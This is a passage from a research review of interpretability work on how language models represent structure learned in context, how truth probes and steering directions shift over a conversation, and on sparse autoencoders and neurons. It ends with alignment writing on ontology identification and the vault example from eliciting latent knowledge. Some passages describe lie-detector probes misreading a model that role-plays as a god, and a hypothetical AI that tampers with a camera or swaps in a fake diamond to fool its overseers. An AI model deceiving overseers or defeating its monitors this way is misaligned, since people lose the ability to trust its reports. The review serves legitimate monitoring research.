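Arditi therefore suggests that the grid is a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix each word with the word before it, always one of its neighbours. For example, if ten words on a ring start with unrelated vectors and each gains half of each neighbour's vector, the cosine similarity between neighbours rises from 0 (unrelated) to 2/3, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. It rises to 1/6 for words two steps apart and stays at 0 for the rest. These similarities already reflect the layout of the ring, although nothing has used them to predict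 a word. Arditi got a clear 4 × 4 grid by mixing random vectors in the same way. But previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone does not explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) think in *Belief or Circuitry* that language models use both copying and a representation of the overall structure. They gave Llama prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, they found the two shapes in separate directions of the activations, whereas they would expect copying to blend them.

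They also patched the final token's activations from a run on one structure into a run on the other. Patching late in the network made the model favour neighbours that had never appeared together in the receiving prompt. However, those pairs had appeared in the prompt that supplied the activations, so the patch could have carried over a next word copied from that prompt. Their energy measure also provides little evidence that the model was learning the ring, because it rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen.

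Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They put four words on each square of a hidden grid and showed the model one of the four at random whenever a walk through the grid reached that square. They left some pairs of words from neighbouring squares out of the prompt. Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, still favoured these unseen neighbours over words from elsewhere on the grid, though less clearly than pairs it had seen.

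A model cannot do that by copying exact pairs. But the four words on each square had related meanings, such as four foods or four animals, so a model that had seen "bread" lead to "horse" might expect "cheese" to lead to an animal too. That requires a link between two groups of words, but not a map of the grid.

### A new order for the days

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated the new structure in the prompt instead of leaving the model to infer it from examples. They told the model that the calendar had been redefined, listed the days in a scrambled order, and added that the last day leads back to the first. One possible order is Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday.

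The prompt ends with a question, such as what comes two steps after Monday. David and Fomin recorded the activations at the very last token, three quarters of the way through the network, and averaged them for each day over 36 versions of the question. They then compared the distances between these averages with the number of steps between the days:

| Pair of days | Steps apart in the new order | Steps apart in the normal week |
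|---|---|---|
| Monday and Friday | 1 | 3 |
| Saturday and Wednesday | 1 | 3 |
| Thursday and Friday | 2 | 1 |
| Monday and Tuesday | 3 | 1 |

A rank correlation over all 21 pairs of days measures whether days further apart in an order also tend to be further apart in the activations. For Gemma-31B, averaged over ten scrambled orders, the correlation was +0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal one. For months, the correlations were +0.81 and +0.05. The new order also appeared when the prompt ended by only mentioning a day or telling a short story about it, so the question about steps did not produce it.

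David and Fomin tested whether the model was representing a ring or only places in a list, where Saturday at number seven would be as far as possible from Wednesday at number one. When they removed the statement that the last day leads back to the first, those two days were 2.09 times as far apart as typical neighbours in Gemma-31B. With the statement, the ratio fell to 1.09. Mentioning the two days together without saying that one follows the other left it at 2.19, so the ring depended on the stated relation. The effect was weaker in Qwen-27B, a model from Alibaba, where the statement lowered the ratio from 1.96 to 1.36.

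These results seem to contradict Park and colleagues' finding that the weekdays kept their normal order. Stating a rule may work better than giving examples, and David and Fomin also used much larger models. But Park and colleagues averaged activations at the day words themselves, where David and Fomin also found the normal order. David and Fomin saw the new order take over by the end of the sentence. A model can therefore represent both orders while processing a single prompt, and the order a probe detects would depend on the token.

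David and Fomin then arranged the seven days in a family tree, with one day at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. The ring disappeared, and the distances between days now correlated with their difference in level (0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B). Reordering the days around a ring could not produce this pattern. David and Fomin also made trees from everyday nouns with no usual order, such as "river", "chair" and "tiger". The correlation was about 0.9 for a small tree. For 31 words on five levels, it was 0.73 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen.

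The activations form a tree only loosely, because they mainly reflect a word's level rather than its family. Words on the same level lay close together, while parents and children were the farthest apart. In the seven-word tree, a word's level also matches its role in the prompt. The top word appears only as a parent, the middle two as both parent and child, and the bottom four only as children. The larger tree is a better test because its three middle levels all contain words that appear in both roles.

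### Replacing one day with another

A shape in the activations may have no effect on the answer, so David and Fomin used activation patching to test whether this one does. In the order above, the day one step after Monday is Friday. They first saved the model's activations for Tuesday as it read the same redefined order. They then asked the model which day comes one step after Monday, and replaced Monday's activations with Tuesday's at one layer. An answer of Saturday would mean that the model had followed Tuesday's place in the new order, and Wednesday would mean that it had followed the normal week.

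The experiment covered all 42 ways to replace one of the seven days with another, using two scrambled orders. In Gemma-31B, patching at the middle of the network always produced the day that comes next in the new order, a success rate of 1.00 compared with 0.14 for guessing. When the prompt kept the normal week, the same kind of patch always produced the normal next day. A random vector of the same size did no better than chance. Writing the activations to a neighbouring token also did no better than chance, except in the earliest layers.

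The table shows how both results depend on the model. The patching columns give each model's success at its best layer.

| Model | Correlation with new order | Correlation with normal order | Patching, new order | Patching, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
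| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Only the three largest models passed the test under both orders at a layer where writing to the wrong token had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the grid experiments, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the new order. The activations of even the smallest Gemma model followed the new order, while those of the larger Qwen-9B stayed closer to the normal week, so size is not the only factor.

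The patching result shows that the answer depends on which day's activations the model has and on the order in the prompt, but not that the model uses the ring. With Tuesday's activations in place of Monday's, a model could find Tuesday in the prompt's list and read off the next day, much as an induction circuit would. Results from Qwen-9B partly support this reading. Its activations hardly followed the new order, yet 89% of its patched answers did. However, this patching was done at an early layer, where writing to the wrong token also changed the answer.

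David and Fomin acknowledge that their test does not identify the direction in the activations that carries the order. A better test, which they leave to future work, would push the activations for their redefined weeks round the ring and check whether the answer moves by the same number of days. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steer models along curved shapes in this way. They report that distances along the shape match differences in the model's output, including in new tasks that the model learns from the prompt.

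### Structures that models struggle to use

If Gemma-31B could read positions off its new ring, it should be able to take several steps at once, as it nearly always does with the normal week. With a redefined week, it got one-step questions right but did worse on longer ones, averaging 57% across questions of one to six steps. When the prompt told it to work through the order one step at a time, it got every question right. The same instruction raised Qwen-27B's score from 44% to 99%. One would expect these results if the models were looking up each next day in the prompt.

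In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in four open-weight models that had to infer the structure. They gave the models random walks like those in the grid experiment and confirmed that the activations took on the right shape. The models reliably continued a walk when it began their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and formatting tokens separated its last word from the answer, although the shape was just as clear. Copying could explain this too, because an induction circuit predicts what follows the current token, and in the second case that token was no longer a word from the walk.

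In another task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the models had to produce a new pair. They got about 40% right on a 4 × 4 grid. When Lepori and colleagues gave them each word's coordinates, the models did much better, and some scored above 75%. So the models could learn the rule from examples but could not reliably get the words' positions from the grid they had inferred. Their activations also reflected the grid less faithfully for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that researchers can decode them but they do not affect the answer.

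Models that reason in text before answering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models answered accurately once they had the coordinates. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

David and Fomin's prompts are closer to the version with coordinates because they state the structure, so their success is compatible with these failures. A model may be able to follow relations stated in the prompt while making little use of relations it has only inferred.

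### When a task representation appears

Whether a structure shows up also depends on the kind of task. Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply a model's activations change direction from one token to the next. When the activations follow a straighter path, the next token should be easier to predict. On a 6 × 6 grid of words, the paths became straighter as the context grew. Over five context lengths, their straightness correlated at 0.87 with how strongly the model favoured neighbouring words.

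Hosseini and colleagues found no such trend for answers in prompts made up of separate examples, such as "Latvia" followed by "Riga", although the formatting between question and answer did become straighter with each example. In a set of riddles, the answers became less straight. The researchers compare a language model to a Swiss Army knife, with different tools for different tasks. They tested one model and did not intervene on its activations, so they can say that one sign of learning is missing from these tasks, but not what the model does instead.

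In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied when a model represents such a task. In one of their prompts, pairs such as "true" and "false" show that the task is to give opposites. They copied the activations at one token into a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then gave opposites. Activations from the colon just before the answer worked well for 12 of 14 simple tasks. Activations from the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" that opens each question, almost never did. Yet after a full example in the prompt, a linear probe could identify the task from nearly all of these tokens.

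*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also reports that researchers could decode a hidden context before the item to be judged had appeared. Their accuracy was 0.794 in sessions where the model made the right inference and 0.755 in the others.

So the information is present throughout, but the form that makes the model perform the task appears only when the model is about to answer. Chen and colleagues described people's planning in mazes similarly, saying that obstacles enter the construal only when the imagined route runs into them. The active form in language models can also be quite narrow. When the prompt asked for a different operation on each of several words, the colon's activations supported only the first operation, and representations of the later ones appeared at the commas between answers.

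Two counting tasks were exceptions. Even with 32 examples in the original prompt, the copied activations recovered less than half of the model's accuracy on them. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need information spread over several tokens or layers, which copying a single token's activations from one layer would miss. They also warn that people who steer a model should not assume its task state is stable, and may have to set it again at each new part of the task.

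### Rearrangement or construction

A model is very unlikely to handle the redefined weeks by selecting from stored orders, because seven days can form 360 different rings and twelve months can form nearly 20 million. This is rearrangement, since the days are familiar and only the relations among them have changed. The rearrangement is limited to part of the network's processing, because the day's own token still encodes the normal order.

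The nouns have no stored order to rearrange, so David and Fomin conclude that the model must build the structure from the prompt. These structures are small, with at most 31 words. The patching tests covered only days and months, so the result is better evidence about what the model represents than about what it reasons with. For words that already have an order, they leave open whether the model reshapes the stored ring or builds a new one, because their measurements would look the same either way.

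Even a structure a model builds for one prompt may rest on something fixed. Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that models track the facts in a prompt by the order in which they appear. Suppose a prompt contains "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear". A question about Bob moves the activations towards a position that stands for the second fact, and that position is much the same whatever the names and foods. If the prompt is "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The activations for questions about people like Carol were closer to the position for the second fact in more than 96% of cases.

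Zhou measured how a model's activations changed between questions about different facts, averaged the change over many lists, and added this average to the activations for a question about a new list of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered using the fact the vector pointed to in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

A model could handle a redefined week the same way, by assigning each day to a standard position based on its place in the list. The positions would then be a fixed part of the model's ontology, and the prompt would only determine which day goes where. Zhou did not test redefined weeks, and list positions alone would not put Saturday next to Wednesday.

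## When an internal direction changes its meaning

When a prompt redefines the week, the positions of the days in a language model's activations change. Anyone who had already fitted a probe would have to check whether its readings still meant the same thing. A linear probe's weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probe's score. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one such direction, which separates factual answers from non-factual ones, through several conversations.

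### Fitting a direction for "factual"

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. To fit the probe, they used yes-or-no questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the conversation, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The model read each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded its activations as it processed that last word. This let them see how it represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They fitted a logistic regression, a common linear probe, on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

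To summarise how well the direction separates the answers, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over the questions

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when non-factual ones do.

The researchers balanced the questions so that "Yes" was right as often as "No", which cancels out a general preference for "Yes" in the total. Suppose the probe scores factual answers 4 points above non-factual ones, but also adds 1 point to every "Yes". The difference is then 5 when the factual answer is "Yes" and 3 when it is "No". These add up to 8, as they would without the extra point. But the total doesn't show how much the results vary between questions. Differences of 1, 1 and −5 add up to a margin of −3, even though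 the probe ranks two of the three pairs correctly.

In a warm-up experiment, the user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the two examples that follow, the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this prompt, false answers to held-out questions scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

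Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had been tracking the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about truth probes in general: if a model always does what the prompt prescribes, fitting a probe to its activations cannot separate truth from the prescribed answer. The question about sound shows why:

| Prompt | Answer | True? | Called for? |
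|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | yes | yes |
| None | Yes | no | no |
| Opposite day | No | yes | no |
| Opposite day | Yes | no | yes |

A probe for truth and a probe for the expected answer agree on the first two rows and disagree on the last two. For the rest of their experiments, the researchers therefore trained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. They then chose the layer where it did best on held-out general questions, including when those questions came after the conversations they planned to study, so the direction had a good chance of keeping its meaning.

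### Answers that change sides

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published research, is about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At different points in each conversation, the researchers tested the direction on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

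The margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations, so the factual answers now lay on the non-factual side. Gemma's own answers changed too, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
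| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

A lie detector based on this direction would have tended to give wrong readings on the same questions that Gemma had started answering wrongly. The chakras conversation is the more convincing of the two, because people disagree about what counts as a factual answer to some questions about machine consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly for that reason.

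Replaying a script is slightly artificial, so they also repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The direction flipped in much the same way. It also flipped whether or not they had trained the probe on opposite-day prompts, which suggests that a conversation changes something the opposite-day control doesn't capture.

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a turn in which the user asks the model to review its behaviour and the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for questions about chakras moved much of the way back but did not become positive. To the researchers' surprise, the margin for general questions fell even though Gemma still got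 94.8% of them right, so the direction does not just track what the model will answer.

Stories had much less effect. Gemma's representations of the relevant facts hardly moved after it had apparently written a long science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So it seems to matter that the model has been speaking as a conscious model, since reading about one is not enough to produce the flip.

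The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker flips, and the 4B version changed little. Larger models may adapt their representations more, or the smallest model may just be worse at following a long conversation. Qwen3 14B got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even without a conversation, so it provided no reliable baseline for measuring change.

### Role play or changed belief

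Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role play, in which the model's representations adapt to the character it is playing without a deeper change in what it knows or believes. The argument between two copies of the model is the best evidence for this, because something that reverses with every change of speaker is not much like a belief. The weak effect of stories is also consistent with this interpretation.

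A model that is playing a role may or may not still represent the truth while it does so. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that a truth probe can fail even when a different linear probe could still recover the truth. Lampinen and colleagues used the same direction throughout each conversation, so someone would have to fit a new probe to activations from the conversation to find out whether the truth was still there. A fair test for the refrigerator's price during a fire needs a new probe for the same reason.

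For example, suppose the activations contain two variables. T is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. R is +1 for an answer that the current character believes and −1 for one it doesn't. With no conversation, T and R are always equal. They are also equal on opposite day, if the character still knows the truth and is only saying the reverse. The training data then cannot separate them, and the probe might settle on T + 2R. After the chakras conversation, it would give these scores:

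| Answer | T | R | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, general fact | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| False, general fact | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| True, about chakras | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| False, about chakras | −1 | 1 | 1 |

As in the experiment, the answers about chakras have changed sides and the general facts have not, yet T and R have kept their meanings. This is only one possible explanation, because Lampinen and colleagues have not established the mechanism. A model that no longer represented which answers about chakras were true could produce the same readings.

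Their main experiments also don't show that the model uses the direction, since they read it after the answer was already in place. For a causal test, they fitted a different direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations. With no prior conversation, this made Gemma more inclined to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "No". In the consciousness conversation, steering had a similar effect before and after, so a user who checked only that conversation would have missed the reversal.

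Even within one context, the effect of a direction may depend on how strongly it is applied. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, so the result shows what a network can do with a direction, but it is weaker evidence about directions that people find by comparing true and false answers. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good account of which directions are natural.

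Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few concepts, and they used few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions. They also note that asking a question might shift the role the model is playing. Their results show that a direction with over 90% accuracy in one setting can mislead in another, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### One dictionary for every text

To fit a probe, researchers first have to decide which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without labels. They became popular because many individual neurons seemed to have no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector x as a combination of a few of them:

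x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

loss = (error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (penalty for active entries)

Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, fᵢ is how strongly that entry is active, b is a constant vector, and λ sets how heavily training penalises using many entries. After training, the entries are the same for every word of every text. Researchers usually label an entry by looking at texts that activate it strongly. When they apply that label to the entry in other texts, they assume it means the same thing there. Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results make this assumption doubtful, although they did not test any sparse autoencoders.

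Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found a different assumption in the loss itself. The penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Minimising the loss amounts to looking for the most probable set of active entries, if one believes beforehand that a set z has a probability proportional to exp(−λ × penalty). Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the probability for the text becomes

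P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

This is the formula for independent events. It implies that, in a passage about a kitchen fire, an entry for "fire" is no more likely to be active at a word if it was active at the previous one. It also implies that the tenth word of a passage needs about as many entries as the five-hundredth.

Lubana and colleagues found that a language model's activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. An autoencoder limited to fewer entries than the activations have dimensions has to switch between sets of entries even for neighbouring points, which breaks a smooth shape into pieces. When the researchers repeated the experiment with words on an invented grid, ordinary sparse autoencoders recovered the grid only partly.

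These results show that the tool handles context badly, which is a reason to be careful with it when context rearranges the concepts. They don't prove that an entry changes its meaning. An entry for "fire" could stand for fire everywhere and still tend to stay active for a whole paragraph.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested on two language models whether a large enough dictionary would find the network's basic concepts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

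Researchers tested for completeness by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added entry improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For GPT-2 Small, 657 entries in a 1,536-entry dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a 768-entry dictionary.

To see whether a sparse autoencoder's entries could be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on them. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words beginning with a capital E. These breakdowns captured only about 55% of the variation among the entries. But when GPT-4o-mini was given a description of a breakdown, it picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

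The penalty helps explain why larger dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two active entries to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one, so the penalty is smaller. Both descriptions are accurate, but "blue square" counts as one of the network's basic concepts only under the larger dictionary.

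Leask and colleagues therefore advise people to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task. This makes the dictionary a task-specific ontology for whoever is studying the network. The network may still have canonical units of its own, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about that.

### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

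These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one meaning and grew to cover neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

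A more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single computational role or one that far outweighs the others, though some have several. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted whether they would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy in a comparison with random text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had also found that neurons describe activations as sparsely as the entries of sparse autoencoders do.

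*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same in both cases, though someone who looked only at the inputs might think it had two unrelated functions.

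Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This stability across layers does not show that a neuron's meaning stays the same from one turn of a conversation to the next, which is where the factuality direction failed.

The evidence also comes from a limited range of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on unusual material, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Redefined weeks and invented grids would be good examples. Until someone runs such tests, the neuron results are strongest for familiar text, where we would least expect a model to need a new ontology.

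### The same letters in new words

Stable neurons and unstable directions can exist in the same network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to. The context determines only the multiple. Lampinen and colleagues' probe reads the running total, to which many neurons have contributed.

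In the example with T and R, one group of neurons could supply T and another could supply R. Each neuron would then keep the same function throughout the conversation, even though the probe's reading flipped. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of difference between neurons and directions. Linsefors thinks that models fit extra concepts into the residual stream by using slightly overlapping directions, but don't do so in their neurons.

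Knowing what each neuron means would be a real advance, but a model can need a very large number of neurons for a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost as good as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model whose factuality direction flipped is also this largest size. Even if only one or two neurons changed a reading, someone would still have to search for them among all the others.

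If neurons kept the same meanings across tasks, that would count against the idea that a network makes everything anew for each task. The network could still combine those neurons to build a new variable. Similarly, someone who already has the concepts of blue, stove and exit can combine them into a new variable, such as the number of blue objects between the stove and the nearest exit. To find a new variable in the network, researchers would need to study how the neurons act together during that task, because a list of what each neuron represents would not include it.

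The analogy with letters is imperfect because later layers could respond to a neuron's output vector differently in different contexts, even though the vector can't change after training. Shone and Dunlap's result makes this less likely across layers, but the steering experiment with chakras shows that it can happen to a direction in the residual stream. Neurons also can't yet replace probes in practice, since in Shone and Dunlap's tests they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

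### Checking a probe in more than one context

A probe's accuracy depends on the context in which it is tested, and some changes of context reduce it more than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions worked well with more or less formal wording but failed on negated statements and on questions from another source. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the truth direction changed with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. Questions that required counting over a list of more than two items could reduce a probe's accuracy to chance, even on a familiar subject. Users therefore need to test a probe on the particular changes of context they expect in use.

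The tests also have to cover the right questions within each context. Testing Gemma's factuality direction halfway through the chakras conversation with questions about sound and space would have missed the problem, because those answers had not moved along the direction. Only questions about chakras revealed the change. Similarly, if a household robot has a probe that detects people, testing the probe during a fire on someone standing in plain view would not be enough. The test should include whatever the fire might lead the robot to represent differently, such as a person blocking the exit.

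Examples from one conversation resemble each other, so putting them in both the training and test sets makes a probe look better than it is. *When Context Changes* (2026) avoids this by keeping each of its 1,200 dialogues entirely in one set. In two models, the resulting probes were about 90% accurate at identifying the current value of something that had changed during the dialogue. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers intervened on the activations and compared the effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

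Comparing a trained network with an untrained one matters because probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, which appeared to respond to photographs of people because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If a probe does as well on an untrained network, its success is weak evidence of what the trained one has learned.

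Anyone who reports a probe should say where they validated it. The claim "detects false statements with 99% accuracy" leaves out most of what a user needs to know, such as the model and layer, the topics, whether a conversation came before the questions, and the separate results for each context. If the probe fails in one context, a new probe fitted there needs its own test data, and the new probe's success would not make the old one safe to use.

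Refitting a probe for every context is impractical, so methods that model the effect of context directly would be better. Lubana and colleagues offer one called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, and penalises active entries only in the new part. When trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed them about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The predictable part grouped the words of a story by event and clearly recovered the grid of words. The researchers then replaced the last word's position in this part with that of another word, and the model's predictions changed as the grid implied for four of the nine words they tried.

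Temporal Feature Analysis still uses one dictionary for every text. It can show how the context changes which entries are active, but someone who labels an entry at the start of a conversation can't be sure the label still fits at the end. To check, they could run the method on the chakras conversation and compare what the same entries do before and after the model starts calling itself a god.

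## Finding human concepts in a system whose concepts change with the task

A probe fitted in one context can fail in another. Alignment researchers ran into the same difficulty before large language models existed, when they tried to work out how to give an AI system a goal.

### Goals written in an old ontology

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The goal looks easy to define, because diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the same example, describes two difficulties. The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and therefore may not know what carbon is. Or they may know this and still be unable to find carbon in the agent's model of the world.

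Suppose the programmers know only the atomic physics of 1900. They restrict the agent to models in which atoms are the basic objects, and define its goal, making diamond, by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then runs experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its models can describe these directly. The simplest model that fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing a giant computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it is not obvious what it would do as a result.

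A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and offers no formula for it. In the comments, one reader objects that the example encourages people to write goals directly into a hand-made model. An agent that learned a concept from its perceptions could presumably relearn it under new physics by the same method, but it would have to do so whenever its ontology changed.

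An agent may change its ontology often, even if it rarely discovers new physics. In Arbital's example, a realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. It would also probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are. So the original statement of the problem already included an ontology that varies with the task, but according to Arbital there was no known formal account of how to reason with one.

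Four years earlier, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had proposed a way to carry a goal from one model to another. The agent has a utility function U₀ for the states of its old model but now believes a new one. De Blanc's method maps each new state s to a probability distribution φ over the old states t, and gives s their average utility:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t), summed over the old states

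To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model replace the other. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four locations, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search, with a second goal added for comparison.

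| New location | Old location | Utility, if the goal is the right end | Utility, if the goal is old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its value, as one would hope. A goal about a less distinctive place becomes less precise, and standing in the middle of the longer corridor counts as half a success.

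De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models to share the same sensors and actions. De Blanc expected that, in practice, programmers would specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. They could not do that for an agent that constructs ontologies nobody foresaw.

### The vault

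Neural networks learn their ontologies without anyone specifying them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this case with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes video from a camera and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system then picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can also produce video that looks good.

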